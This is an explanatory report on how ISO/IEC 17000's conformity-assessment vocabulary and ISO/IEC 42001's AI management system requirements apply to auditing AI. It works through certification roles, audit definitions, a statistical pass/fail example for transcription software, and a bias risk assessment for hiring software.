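# ISO/IEC 17000 and ISO/IEC 42001 as bases for auditing AI systems

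## Who writes the standards, who audits and who relies on the result

ISO/IEC 17000 is an international standard that defines the vocabulary of conformity assessment, the activity of showing whether stated requirements are fulfilled. Its definitions of terms such as audit, certification and accreditation apply to every industry. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. An outside body can audit an organisation against those requirements and issue a certificate if the organisation meets them.

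Most people learn of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a press release or a badge on a website. To judge how far to rely on it, they need to know who wrote the requirements, who audited the organization, and what the audit covered.

### ISO, IEC and the two committees

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom, DIN in Germany and ANSI in the United States. These bodies write the standards together in technical committees, each with its own field. According to ISO's *Consumers and Standards*, IEC deals with electrical and electrotechnical matters and ISO with nearly everything else, apart from telecommunications, which belongs to the International Telecommunication Union. ISO and IEC run a joint committee, JTC 1, for information technology.

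IEC publishes standards and also administers systems through which third parties assess electrical and electronic products. ISO does not certify or accredit anyone, and it forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. A company therefore cannot be "certified by ISO", but another organisation can certify it against an ISO standard.

CASCO, ISO's Committee on Conformity Assessment, wrote ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the current edition of ISO/IEC 17000. The committee has existed since 1970 and writes the general rules for assessment, whatever is being assessed. JTC 1/SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee of JTC 1, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. ISO dates the subcommittee to 2017, and ANSI provides its secretariat.

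SC 42 took more than three years to develop ISO/IEC 42001. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), it set up an advisory group on a management system standard in October 2019, approved a study to justify the project in April 2020, and approved the project plan that October. The standard was published in 2023. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the project plan was already two years old. This pace is normal when many national bodies have to agree, but it means that a standard for AI has to be general enough to remain applicable after the systems its drafters knew have been replaced.

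Questions such as how to certify an AI system require both CASCO's expertise in assessment and SC 42's expertise in AI, so the two committees share a working group. It has drafted ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for people who design assessment schemes for AI systems. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) lists 3 November 2026 as the closing date for the public enquiry on the draft. International guidance on building certification schemes for AI systems is therefore still in draft three years after the publication of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI in an organisation.

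### Voluntary standards and binding law

A standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 is an agreement among its drafters on how to do something, and no authority fines a company merely for ignoring it. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Standards and Regulations Summary report v1.1* (2023) explains that experts develop standards by consensus and organisations choose whether to apply them, whereas a regulation binds everyone it covers.

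Any obligation to follow a standard comes from a contract or statute, not from the standard itself. A purchaser can write a standard into a contract, and a legislator can refer to one in a statute, without changing its text. ISO notes that certification is a legal or contractual requirement in some industries.

A certificate is not a finding that its holder obeys the law. In guidance for its drafters, ISO (2019) places the enforcement of legal duties outside the scope of its standards and gives legislation precedence over them. It assumes that users of its standards will comply with the law. An auditor working from such a standard may well find a legal breach, but a court or regulator can still reach its own conclusion about a certified company.

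### One certificate from committee to customer

Axis Bank, one of the largest private banks in India, received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at a ceremony in January 2026. Its certification involved nearly every role in this kind of AI audit.

By then, the SC 42 committee had published the requirements, and it had no say in whether Axis Bank met them. The bank's role was to set up the policies, assign the responsibilities and keep the records that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

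Next came BSI, a certification body, which is an organisation that audits clients and issues certificates to them. According to BSI's *Axis Bank is first FS institution globally to receive AI certification* (2026), the audit covered the bank's AI governance, risk management and project execution practices. Auditing these practices is different from testing whether a particular credit model is accurate. The sentence beneath the headline makes a narrower claim than the headline does, that Axis Bank is the first financial institution BSI has certified to this standard. Other certification bodies may have certified one earlier.

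An accreditation body assesses whether a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent. BSI (2025) announced in November that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001, as had the Dutch accreditation body, RvA. The American body, ANAB, also accredited BSI in March 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, UKAS assesses certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to anyone who certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for those who certify AI management systems. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 only in July 2025, so for at least a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, certification bodies had no finished rules on what their auditors needed to know about AI.

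Certification bodies can choose whether to seek accreditation, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. ISO says elsewhere that a body without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. But without it, the customer has no independent confirmation that the auditor is competent, and two certificates can look alike on a website even when only one comes from an accredited body.

Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has run the arrangement under which accreditation bodies in different countries recognise one another's work. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026), it replaced two older bodies, IAF and ILAC, and maintains confidence through peer evaluation. Accreditation bodies examine each other against a common standard, with no final inspector above them.

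The people who rely on the certificate, such as a corporate client choosing a bank, a regulator or an insurer, have seen none of the audit, but they can confirm that the certificate is real. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* points them to CertSearch, a database that holds only accredited certificates, or to the certification body itself. A customer of Axis Bank would have to check one of these sources to find out which accreditation, if any, covers the bank's certificate, because BSI's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself show that every certificate BSI issues is accredited.

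BSI certifies the bank's management system, UKAS accredits BSI, and peer evaluators assess UKAS. Each added layer makes it more likely that the auditor was competent, but does not widen the scope of the audit.

The roles are distinct, but the organisations that fill them overlap, so a customer would be wrong to assume that they are unconnected. BSI, the British member of ISO, helps to write ISO standards and sells certification against them. JTC 1's list of SC 42 officers gives BSI as the national body of both conveners of one joint working group. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits certification bodies. This overlap does not show that anyone has compromised a standard or an audit. Expertise in a young field is scarce, and the same institutions tend to supply it.

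### Model, system, product and organisation

ISO/IEC 17000 allows almost anything to be the object of an assessment, including a product, a process, a system, a claim, a person or an organisation. People who talk about assessing AI often don't specify the object. For example, "the AI" in a bank's chatbot may refer to at least four things.

NatWest, a British bank, has a customer chatbot named Cora. According to Reuters' *NatWest seals milestone UK banking collaboration with OpenAI* (2025), the bank agreed with OpenAI to use its technology to improve Cora and a separate assistant for staff. In such an arrangement, the model is what OpenAI trained, a very large set of numbers that, with the code to run it, turns input text into output text. The system is the model and the software around it, which for a bank would typically include standing instructions, a search function over the bank's documents,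 filters, and perhaps a link to account data. The product is what the bank offers customers, including its interface, stated purpose and route to a human adviser. The bank and OpenAI are the two organisations behind the model, the system and the product.

An auditor could examine any of them, but against different requirements. The ones in this table are invented for illustration.

| Object | In the chatbot's case | A requirement that an auditor might check |
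|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that the developer trained | It refuses to help plan a cyberattack |
| System | The model with the bank's instructions, documents, filters and data links | It never shows one customer another customer's details |
| Product | The chatbot as the bank offers it to the public | A customer with a complaint can reach a person |
| Organisation | The bank and, separately, the developer | A named manager reviews the risks before each release |

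A good result in one row gives little assurance about the next. The model may refuse every dangerous request and still quote customers the wrong price once a bank has connected it to an outdated list of fees. The same system may be used in two products, a staff assistant and a public chatbot, and an error that a trained employee would catch in the assistant reaches customers directly through the chatbot. A well-run bank can still deploy a poor chatbot, and a good chatbot may be the result of luck at a careless bank.

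The organisation's size also matters. NatWest Group said it had more than 275 AI projects, with around 25 uses in production. An audit of how a bank of that size manages AI would cover the processes that govern all these projects. The auditor could do the job properly whether they studied the chatbot closely or hardly at all.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole from one part, such as evaluating a component in isolation and treating the result as enough to assess the risk from the full system or the company. They also distinguish developers, who train models or significantly extend what those models can do, from companies that only deploy what others have built. A bank that connects a purchased model to its own documents would normally be a deployer.

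They conclude from this that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model or system on which the company builds. Whether that is true depends on the requirement. NatWest could check whether Cora states mortgage rates correctly by asking it a few thousand questions, without anything from OpenAI. But those questions would not show how OpenAI protects the model against theft, or what OpenAI's staff saw in internal tests before release. The developer holds the evidence for requirements like these, and a bank's auditor who has no access to it must either take the developer's word or leave them out of the audit.

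### Foundation, general-purpose and frontier models

Three terms for the underlying model recur in this field, and people often use them as if they were synonyms.

A foundation model is trained on a broad range of data, and others can adapt it to many different tasks. The term describes the model's place in the supply chain, as the base for products such as a chatbot, a coding tool or a document search. EU law uses the term "general-purpose model", which describes what a model can do. Such a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whereas an older type of model might only have read handwriting or scored loan applications. In practice the two terms cover largely the same models.

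A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Brundage and colleagues include models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. They chose capability over computing power or research spending because, in their view, it relates more directly to risk. Under this definition, a model can stop counting as frontier without changing, because competitors have improved. This will eventually happen to the model behind a bank's chatbot if the bank never replaces it. Developers also sometimes keep a frontier model for internal use, in which case there is no customer-facing product to audit, but the model and the organisation can still be audited.

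In its announcement of BSI's accreditation, UKAS described ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for governing AI responsibly, "ensuring that systems are safe". This wording conflates the organisation with its systems, and having a framework with achieving a result. If a body whose business is the accuracy of such claims can blur these distinctions, a bank customer can hardly be expected to draw them. A customer told that "this AI has been audited" hears that the AI passed, but not which of the four objects the auditor examined, against which requirements, how recently, or with whose accreditation.

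## How ISO/IEC 17000 defines conformity assessment and audit

ISO/IEC 17000 defines an audit as a way of gathering evidence and judging it against requirements. Deciding whether to issue a certificate is a separate, later step, so a product that has been audited has not necessarily passed.

As a hypothetical example, a company sells software that transcribes phone calls and claims that the software gets fewer than 8 words in 100 wrong for each of six English accents (Belfast, Glasgow, Houston, Lagos, Mumbai and Singapore). A hospital thinking of buying the software might ask for "an audit" when it wants a test on its own patients' accents, or a certificate from somebody it trusts.

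### Objects and requirements

ISO/IEC 17000 defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The object of the assessment is the entity the requirements apply to, and a specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated". For the transcription company, the object could be the software, with the requirement that its error rate be below 8% for each accent. The object could also be the company's claim, with the requirement that the claim be true. Hospital staff may expect the software never to invent a drug name, but that expectation is not a specified requirement until someone states it. Until then, the software can pass its assessment without meeting it.

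Requirements can be detailed or as general as "safe to use", but someone has to work out what a general requirement means for a particular object before an assessor can check it. Annex A of the standard explains the principles behind the definitions. In the 2004 version of that annex, ISO/IEC describes a regulator that requires only that products pose no unacceptable safety risk and leaves a certification body to set specific requirements for each type of product. ISO/IEC also advises caution in applying requirements to something they were not written for, such as applying a standard for metal pipes to plastic ones.

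A requirement can be clear and still leave out something important. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but ignores the heating element is of little use to a buyer who wants to know that the pot is electrically safe.

ISO/IEC deliberately left "conformity" undefined, explaining in 2004 that conformity assessment concerns the fulfilment of specified requirements and that conformity is a wider concept. The 2020 edition does not address compliance either. The word "conformity" still appears in the definition of inspection and in the term "statement of conformity", so readers always have to ask what the object conforms with. A label that says an AI product "conforms" without naming the requirements is incomplete.

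Readers will come across two versions of these definitions. The terms began in a guide built around a short list about certifying traditional manufactured goods, and CASCO gave them their own standard in 2004. According to BSI, that edition was left unchanged by three periodic reviews before work on a revision began in 2017, with 51 national bodies taking part. The 2004 definition of conformity assessment covered requirements for "a product, process, system, person or body". The 2020 edition drops this list, and its examples of objects include data, designs, projects and claims, so a training dataset or an advertised error rate now clearly fits the definition. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, still gives the 2004 wording as the official definition on one of its web pages.

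### From selection to surveillance

In 2001 CASCO adopted what it calls the functional approach, which treats every assessment as the same series of functions, whatever is being assessed. Annex A of the 2004 edition names three functions: selection, determination, and review and attestation. Surveillance repeats them where a result has to stay valid. In 2020 ISO/IEC changed the annex only to match the standard's revised terms. These include "decision", which now has its own definition between review and attestation.

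Selection is planning and preparation. The assessor decides what to examine, which requirements apply and which methods to use, and often has to take a sample. For a river that must meet pollution limits, designing the sampling plan is a large job. Even a single bridge may need a sampling plan, because engineers have to choose the critical parts to check for metal fatigue.

Determination is the work of finding out whether the object, or the sample of it, meets the requirements. Audit belongs here. CASCO is revising ISO/IEC 17067, its guide to conformity assessment schemes, and in the 2025 draft ISO/IEC lists auditing as a determination activity alongside testing, inspection, validation and verification. The vote on the draft closed in October 2025, and ISO/IEC plans to publish the final text in March 2027. Everyday cases of testing and inspection are easy to find: ISO/IEC mentions blood tests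 for the former and regular checks of fire extinguishers for the latter. Applied to the transcription software, the five activities would look like this:

| Activity | What the assessor does | With the transcription software | What the activity leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measures characteristics of the object by a set procedure | Plays recordings to the software and counts the errors | A pass or fail, unless the procedure includes a rule for one |
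| Inspection | Examines the object and judges it against detailed requirements, or against general ones by professional judgement | Has an experienced medical secretary judge whether transcripts are fit for patient records | Items that nobody examined, other than the rest of a sampled batch |
| Audit | Obtains information about the object and evaluates objectively how far it meets requirements | Goes through the company's test records and asks how staff chose the speakers | Matters for which nobody set a requirement beforehand |
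| Validation | Confirms that a claim is plausible for a particular intended use | Checks the evidence that the claim will hold in a noisy emergency department | Whether the prediction comes true |
| Verification | Confirms that a claim about past events or results is true | Checks that the tests in March gave the figures in the brochure | Future performance |

None of the five includes attestation, which means issuing a formal statement that the object meets the requirements. A test report can include a statement that the tested items passed, but under the draft of ISO/IEC 17067 that statement applies only to those items.

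The 2020 edition of ISO/IEC 17000 changed the definition of audit more than most. The 2004 edition defined an audit as a "systematic, independent, documented process", and a note tied the word to management systems. The 2020 edition drops all three adjectives and includes products and services in its examples of things to audit. The term therefore covers an audit of an AI product, and an audit does not have to be independent to count as one. ISO/IEC 42001 defines audit separately. Dropping "documented" looks like a step backwards for anyone who wants to check an auditor's work later, though the standards for certification bodies still require records.

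Someone has to define the requirements before the audit so that the auditor knows what information to obtain. An auditor checking error rates may discover that the company stores patients' calls unencrypted. The hospital would want to know, but the discovery is a nonconformity only if a requirement covers storage. An open-ended search for problems is not, by itself, an audit in this sense, which is one reason to ask whether the definition suits frontier models.

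Annex A notes that no general term exists for all determination activities. This may help explain why people outside the field use "audit" for anything from brief testing to full certification. "Evaluation" is not such a term either. According to ERA's *Evaluation*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, the standard for product certifiers uses the word for selection and determination combined. AI researchers usually use it to mean a test of a model. In both senses, an evaluation ends before anyone reviews the evidence and makes a decision.

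Review comes next. The reviewer considers whether the selection and determination activities were suitable, adequate and effective, and what their results show about the requirements. The decision is the conclusion that fulfilment of the requirements "has or has not been demonstrated", so it is yes or no even when an audit finds that an organisation meets most of its requirements. The 17067 draft describes the decision as the defining activity of conformity assessment, and allows one person to review and decide at the same time.

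An assessment may find that the object fails the requirements, or that the evidence is too thin to tell. ISO/IEC 17000 expressly allows for the first outcome in a note to its definition of conformity assessment. Neither outcome supports an attestation, because the standard defines attestation only for the positive case. The assessor may report a nonconformity, but the vocabulary has no negative counterpart to a certificate. A public list of certificate holders therefore does not show who applied and failed.

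In attestation, a statement of conformity can also cover the whole object, including copies and days that nobody examined, so the reviewer has to judge whether the sample supports it. ISO/IEC 17000 uses "scope of attestation" for the range of objects or characteristics that the statement covers, and the scope is the first thing to look for in any certificate. The statement gives assurance, but "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". If a wrong transcript leads to a wrong dose, a contract or statute may settle who is liable, but the certificate does not.

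The name of an attestation depends on who makes it and what it covers. A declaration is an attestation by the first party, usually the supplier. Certification is attestation by a third party, unless it concerns a conformity assessment body's competence, impartiality and consistent operation, in which case it is called accreditation. The 2004 definition of accreditation mentioned only competence. An AI developer can therefore hold a certificate for its management system, but it is incorrect for the developer to advertise itself as "accredited to ISO/IEC 42001".

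Some assessments end with attestation, and the resulting statement may have an expiry date. Where the object changes, or users want continuing assurance, surveillance repeats the assessment activities systematically, so a single check after a complaint does not count. The repeat can be much lighter than the original. An assessor who first tested a product, for example, may later only inspect a sample to confirm that it is still the same product. The body that issued a statement can suspend it, which restricts it temporarily, or withdraw it, which revokes it.

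### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC 17000 classifies assessment activities by the assessor's relationship to the object being assessed. The first party provides the object or is the object. The second party has a user's interest in it. The third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The labels apply to activities rather than firms, so the same consultancy can be a first party in one assessment and a third party in another.

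If the transcription company hires that consultancy to carry out its internal audit, the audit is a first-party activity, even though the consultants work elsewhere, because they act on the company's behalf and under its control. If the hospital sends the same consultants to examine the company, they are doing second-party work. The 2020 edition's examples of first parties include designers, promoters and investors. A fund that owns part of the company and checks its claims is therefore also a first party, even if a sales presentation calls its review "independent".

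ISO/IEC 17000 lists regulators who protect consumers and the public as second parties, along with purchasers and consumer groups, because they represent the interests of users, although in everyday speech a regulator is an outsider. ISO/IEC's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows that this example was added in 2020. On a strict reading, a regulator who tests and approves a product has not certified it, since certification is a third-party act and the standard has no name for second-party attestation. In practice, the term "certification" is used more loosely. Carnahan and Phelps, writing two years before the revision, describe American federal, state and local governments as running certification programmes for everything from meat to amusement rides.

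If a company pays an outside laboratory to test its software and then issues the statement itself, the result is still a declaration, because under Annex A the label depends on who controls the activity and who makes the decision behind the attestation. Similarly, a certification body may use results from the company's own laboratory if the scheme permits it. Carnahan and Phelps say buyers and regulators generally accept declarations where a failure would do little harm, where suppliers face suitable penalties for selling products that don't conform, or where such products can be removed from the market.

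ISO/IEC 17000 has defined impartiality and independence separately since 2020. Impartiality is objectivity about the outcome, which can be understood as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. Independence is freedom from another's control or authority. For example, a rival transcription company is independent of the provider and, as long as it has no use for the software, has no user interest, so its tests meet the definition of a third-party activity. But it would welcome a bad result, so it may not be impartial. The provider's internal auditor may be scrupulously fair but is never independent of the provider.

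The ISO/IEC standard for inspection bodies also separates impartiality from independence, placing impartiality under general requirements and independence under the structure of the organisation. An organisation chart can show who has authority over an assessor, but bias is harder to see from outside. The definition of independence does not mention money, so a certification body that depends on its clients' fees is still a third party if those clients cannot direct its work, though it may not be impartial.

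### Assessing the accent claim

Suppose the transcription company wants a certificate and engages a certification body. The assessment needs a scheme, which is a set of rules that describe the object, identify the requirements and provide the method. According to the 17067 draft, a scheme exists whenever someone performs a conformity assessment, even if nobody has written it down. Here the object is version 4 of the software, working on ordinary phone audio. The requirement is a word error rate below 8% for each of the six accents. The word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words the software substitutes, drops and inserts, and N is the number of words the speakers said.

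Because the requirement applies to each accent, software with error rates of 5% for five accents and 12% for Lagos would fail, even though its average would be about 6.2%. This is a performance requirement, so the company can meet it however it likes. A design requirement, such as a minimum number of hours of Lagos speech in the training data, would be easier to check, but software could meet it and still have a high error rate for callers from Lagos.

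For selection, the certification body has to define who counts as having a Lagos accent and decide how to find a fair range of ages and voices. It needs recordings that the company has never had, because a model trained on the test recordings would look better than it is. It also needs enough speakers. A hundred words from each of a hundred people are more useful than ten thousand words from one person, because software that makes many errors on a voice tends to make them throughout the call. The body chooses 40 speakers per accent.

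Determination in this case is a test in which a laboratory plays the recordings to the software and compares each transcript with one made by people. For Lagos, the average error rate is 7.1%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between speakers. That is below the 8% limit, but another 40 speakers would have given a different average. The standard error is 4/√40, or about 0.63 points, so the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 7.1 + 1.645 × 0.63, or about 8.1%. The laboratory will therefore report a pass if it compares the average with the limit, but a fail if it compares the upper end.

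A decision rule specifies in advance which comparison to use. PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), slides from an accreditation body, states that a laboratory asked for a pass or fail must apply a defined rule that accounts for measurement uncertainty. The stricter rule protects the hospital because the software must pass on every accent, so if its true error rate for any one accent is 8% or more, it has only about a 5% chance of passing overall. But a good product can also fail under this rule. If the software has a 10% chance of failing on each accent through bad luck, and the six samples are independent, its chance of failing on at least one is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. A larger sample reduces this risk. With 160 speakers and the same average and spread, the upper end for Lagos falls to about 7.6%, and the software passes under either rule.

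The certification body could have chosen an audit instead. Its auditors would have obtained the company's test records, asked how staff recruited the speakers and whether they had discarded awkward recordings, and judged how far the evidence showed that the requirement was met. An audit might well cost less, but its result would depend heavily on records the company made.

At the review, someone who did not run the tests notices that nearly all the Mumbai speakers were students at one university. The software's error rate for them was very low, but they don't adequately represent everyone with that accent, so the reviewer sends the work back. The laboratory recruits older speakers for Mumbai and enlarges the Lagos sample to 160. The certification body decides that the software has met the requirement only after all six accents pass. If the laboratory had stopped at 40 speakers for Lagos,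 the certification body would have had to refuse the certificate even though the tests had not shown that the software's error rate was above 8%.

The certificate names the version, the six accents and the type of audio. It covers untested calls of that kind, but gives a hospital in Cardiff no assurance about Welsh callers. If the company had issued the same statement based on the same laboratory results, it would be a declaration. ISO/IEC 17000 has no special term for an approval issued by the hospital after running the tests itself.

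The company says that the error rate *stays* below 8%, and it updates its software every month. The 17067 draft recommends that a scheme set out how far an object can change before it needs a new assessment. This scheme might let the company redesign the screen without a retest but require a full one whenever it replaces the speech model. Between retests, the certification body could check two accents each quarter with fresh recordings. If an update raised the error rate for the Glasgow accent to 11%, the body could suspend the certificate for that accent alone while the company looked for a fix, and withdraw the certificate for that accent if the company found none. A hospital that finds the certificate suspended or withdrawn still has to ask why. The company may have requested the suspension or withdrawal, perhaps because it no longer sells that version. A suspension may also mean only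 that the certification body has temporarily stopped doing this kind of assessment.

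## What ISO/IEC 42001 takes from the general vocabulary and what it requires

ISO/IEC 42001 takes no definition directly from ISO/IEC 17000. It is based on a template for ISO's management system standards, so the two standards define "audit" differently. A certification body that audits an AI management system has to work with both definitions.

### How the terms reach an AI audit

A standard's normative references are the other documents whose content counts as part of its requirements. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) has only one, ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary of AI concepts. This vocabulary names the roles that people and organisations can have in relation to an AI system, such as AI provider, AI producer (which covers developers and testers), AI customer and AI subject (for example, someone whose data the system processes).

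ISO/IEC 42001 takes its management terms from ISO's *Harmonized approach for management system standards* (2021), a template in the *Directives* that govern how committees write standards. The template prescribes identical clause numbers, clause titles, text, common terms and core definitions. Clause 9.2 therefore covers internal audit in both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, describes the two standards as siblings under a common template, with neither derived from the other. A company that already runs an information security management system can reuse much of its procedure for controlling documents and reviewing results.

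SC 42, the AI subcommittee, then added terms for its own purposes. It took the definition of a control, a measure that maintains or modifies risk, from ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management. According to a note to that definition, controls may not always have the intended effect.

A company can build its whole AI management system without consulting ISO/IEC 17000, but the bodies that certify the system need that vocabulary. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), adopts the definitions in ISO/IEC 17000, 17021-1, 42001 and 22989. It also classifies the certification of an AI management system as a third-party activity, as ISO/IEC 17000 defines the term.

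### Two definitions of audit

Broken into parts, the definitions look like this:

| Part of the definition | ISO/IEC 17000 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of activity | "process" | "systematic and independent process" |
| What the auditor obtains | "relevant information about an object of conformity assessment" | "evidence" |
| How the auditor judges it | "evaluating it objectively" | "evaluating it objectively" |
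| What the auditor judges it against | "specified requirements" | "audit criteria" |

ISO/IEC 17000 has to name an object because it applies to everything from rivers to advertising claims. ISO/IEC 42001 can leave the object out because all the audits it requires are of the AI management system. An auditor who examines only a piece of software may have carried out an audit under ISO/IEC 17000, but not the one ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

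ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to ISO 19011, the guide to auditing management systems, for the meaning of "audit criteria". A draft revision of that guide (ISO, 2025) lists policies and processes as possible criteria alongside the requirements of management system standards, so an organisation's own rules can count. If a company's AI policy requires an answer to every complaint within five days and staff take eight, the auditor can report a nonconformity even though no standard sets a time limit. The five-day limit would also be a specified requirement under ISO/IEC 17000, because the company has stated it, so the two definitions differ less on this point than their wording suggests.

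The two standards differ more over what a requirement is. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a requirement need not be stated. It can also be "generally implied or obligatory", where "generally implied" means that custom or common practice implies it. By this definition, an expectation can bind a company before anyone writes it down, though an auditor would probably struggle to defend a nonconformity based on an unwritten custom.

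ISO/IEC 42001 uses the words "systematic" and "independent", which ISO/IEC 17000 dropped in 2020. It does not use "documented", but its clause on internal audit requires records. ISO/IEC 42001 does not define "independent", and it treats an internal audit by the organisation itself as an audit, even though an employee is never independent of an employer in the sense of ISO/IEC 17000. The most sensible reading is that auditors must be independent of the work they examine. For example, the head of data science should not audit the data science team's tests, but a colleague from finance could.

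Unlike ISO/IEC 17000, ISO/IEC 42001 defines conformity as the fulfilment of a requirement and nonconformity as the non-fulfilment of one. A management system standard can hardly do without these definitions, because an organisation must recognise a nonconformity before it can carry out the duties that follow from it.

The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 does not specify which definition of audit takes precedence. This matters little in practice, because an audit that meets the narrower definition in ISO/IEC 42001 will normally meet the broader one too.

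### Scope, policy and objectives

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements for the organisation. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces them unchanged as an Indian standard. Suppose these requirements apply to a 60-person firm that sells hiring software. The software ranks job applications, and an employer's recruiters start reading from the top. The firm also sells an older product that scores video interviews, and its engineers use a coding assistant bought from another company.

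Clause 4 requires the firm to determine the internal and external issues that affect its AI management system, consider the intended purpose of its AI systems, and identify its role in relation to each. It develops and provides the ranking software but is only a customer for the coding assistant. The firm must also identify interested parties, including job applicants and the employers who pay for the software, and determine which of their requirements the management system will address. Applicants may want an explanation of their ranking, but unless a law or contract requires one, the firm may decide that the management system will not cover explanations.

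The firm then sets the scope of the management system and documents it. It must take into account the issues and requirements it has just identified, but no clause obliges it to include every product, or the riskiest one. The definitions allow the system to cover only part of a larger entity, in which case "organization" means that part and "top management" means whoever runs it. The hiring firm includes the ranking software and the coding assistant but leaves out the video product, which it plans to retire.

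Clause 5 requires top management to provide resources, assign responsibilities, build the AI requirements into ordinary business processes and establish an AI policy. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the management system. A one-page policy could meet these requirements. The guidance in Annex B also recommends that the policy include principles for all the organisation's AI work and a process for handling exceptions.

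Clause 6.2 covers AI objectives, which are the results the organisation wants to achieve. They must be consistent with the policy and measurable "if practicable", and the organisation must monitor them and decide who will do what by when. The organisation chooses the content. Annex C suggests eleven objectives, including fairness, safety, privacy and robustness, but the annex is informative, so nobody has to follow it. A firm that sells hiring software could leave fairness out of its objectives, though it would have to reconcile that choice with its own policy and any applicable anti-discrimination law.

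Clauses 7 and 8 require the organisation to make sure that the people whose work affects its AI are competent and know the policy. It must also control its documents, carry out the processes it has planned, and control any outside products and services that matter to the management system. Standards Australia's guide *Spotlight on* (2025) lists the typical documents as the policy, the scope, risk and impact assessments, a treatment plan, competence records, monitoring and event logs, audit reports and the results of management reviews. It also notes that certification is not part of the standard's text. An organisation can therefore meet every requirement without applying for a certificate.

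### Risk assessment and treatment

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", an effect that may be good or bad. ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance standard on AI risk management, takes the same approach. *AI Cards* (2024), a proposal for documenting AI risks under EU law, draws on work by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and notes that this definition is unrelated to potential harm to individuals. The objection is weaker against ISO/IEC 42001 as a whole, because clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. A note also allows the organisation to adopt a definition of risk from its own sector.

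Before assessing any risk, the organisation has to set risk criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such criteria. The hiring firm decides to compare the proportions of women and men who reach the shortlist. If either proportion is less than 0.9 times the other, it will treat the risk of bias as unacceptable. It could have chosen 0.8 or 0.7, or a different measure.

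Repeated assessments must give consistent, valid and comparable results. Each assessment must identify risks, analyse their consequences and (where applicable) their likelihood, determine a level for each risk, compare that level with the criteria and set priorities. The firm runs its software on 2,000 old applications, 1,000 from women and 1,000 from men with similar qualifications. The software shortlists 180 women (18%) and 250 men (25%), a ratio of 0.72, which is well below the limit. The engineers trace the gap to the training data, which came from employers' past decisions. Those employers had often passed over people with career breaks, most of whom were women.

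Clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation to select risk treatment options but does not prescribe which ones. For example, the company StackAware used three, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It accepted a marginal risk that OpenAI might act on its own in a way StackAware did not want. It transferred some of the risk of copyright litigation to OpenAI through OpenAI's indemnification terms. It reduced the risk of leaking sensitive information by requiring its staff to opt out, where possible, of having outside models trained on their inputs.

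The hiring firm could withdraw the product, change it or accept the risk. It retrains the model with career breaks removed from the data, and a second test shortlists 240 men and 221 women, a ratio of about 0.92. The standard calls the remaining gap residual risk, and designated managers must approve both the treatment plan and the acceptance of this risk. If the firm had set its limit at 0.7, the managers could have accepted the original version by the same procedure.

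### Impact assessment and ISO/IEC 42005

Risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation's objectives and what might help or hinder them, while the AI system impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 starts from the people affected. In the impact assessment, the organisation must determine the potential consequences for individuals, groups and societies of deploying the system, using it as intended and misusing it in foreseeable ways. It must also take account of the technical and social setting and the jurisdictions involved. The organisation then considers the results in its risk assessment.

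The hiring firm intends recruiters to read down the list, but a busy employer may reject everyone outside the top 20 unread, which is an easily foreseeable misuse. An applicant whom the software ranks too low would then lose a chance at the job without anyone having looked at the application. The test on old applications could not show this problem, and the software's ratio of 0.92 would be unchanged.

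*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) says the impact assessment is required for systems with a high potential impact. The clause has no such threshold. It requires a process for assessing AI systems, and clause 8.4 requires the organisation to assess them at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes. But the guidance in Annex B recommends that the organisation specify when an assessment is due, for example according to how critical the use is or how sensitive the data are. In practice, an organisation may therefore reserve full assessments for systems it considers important.

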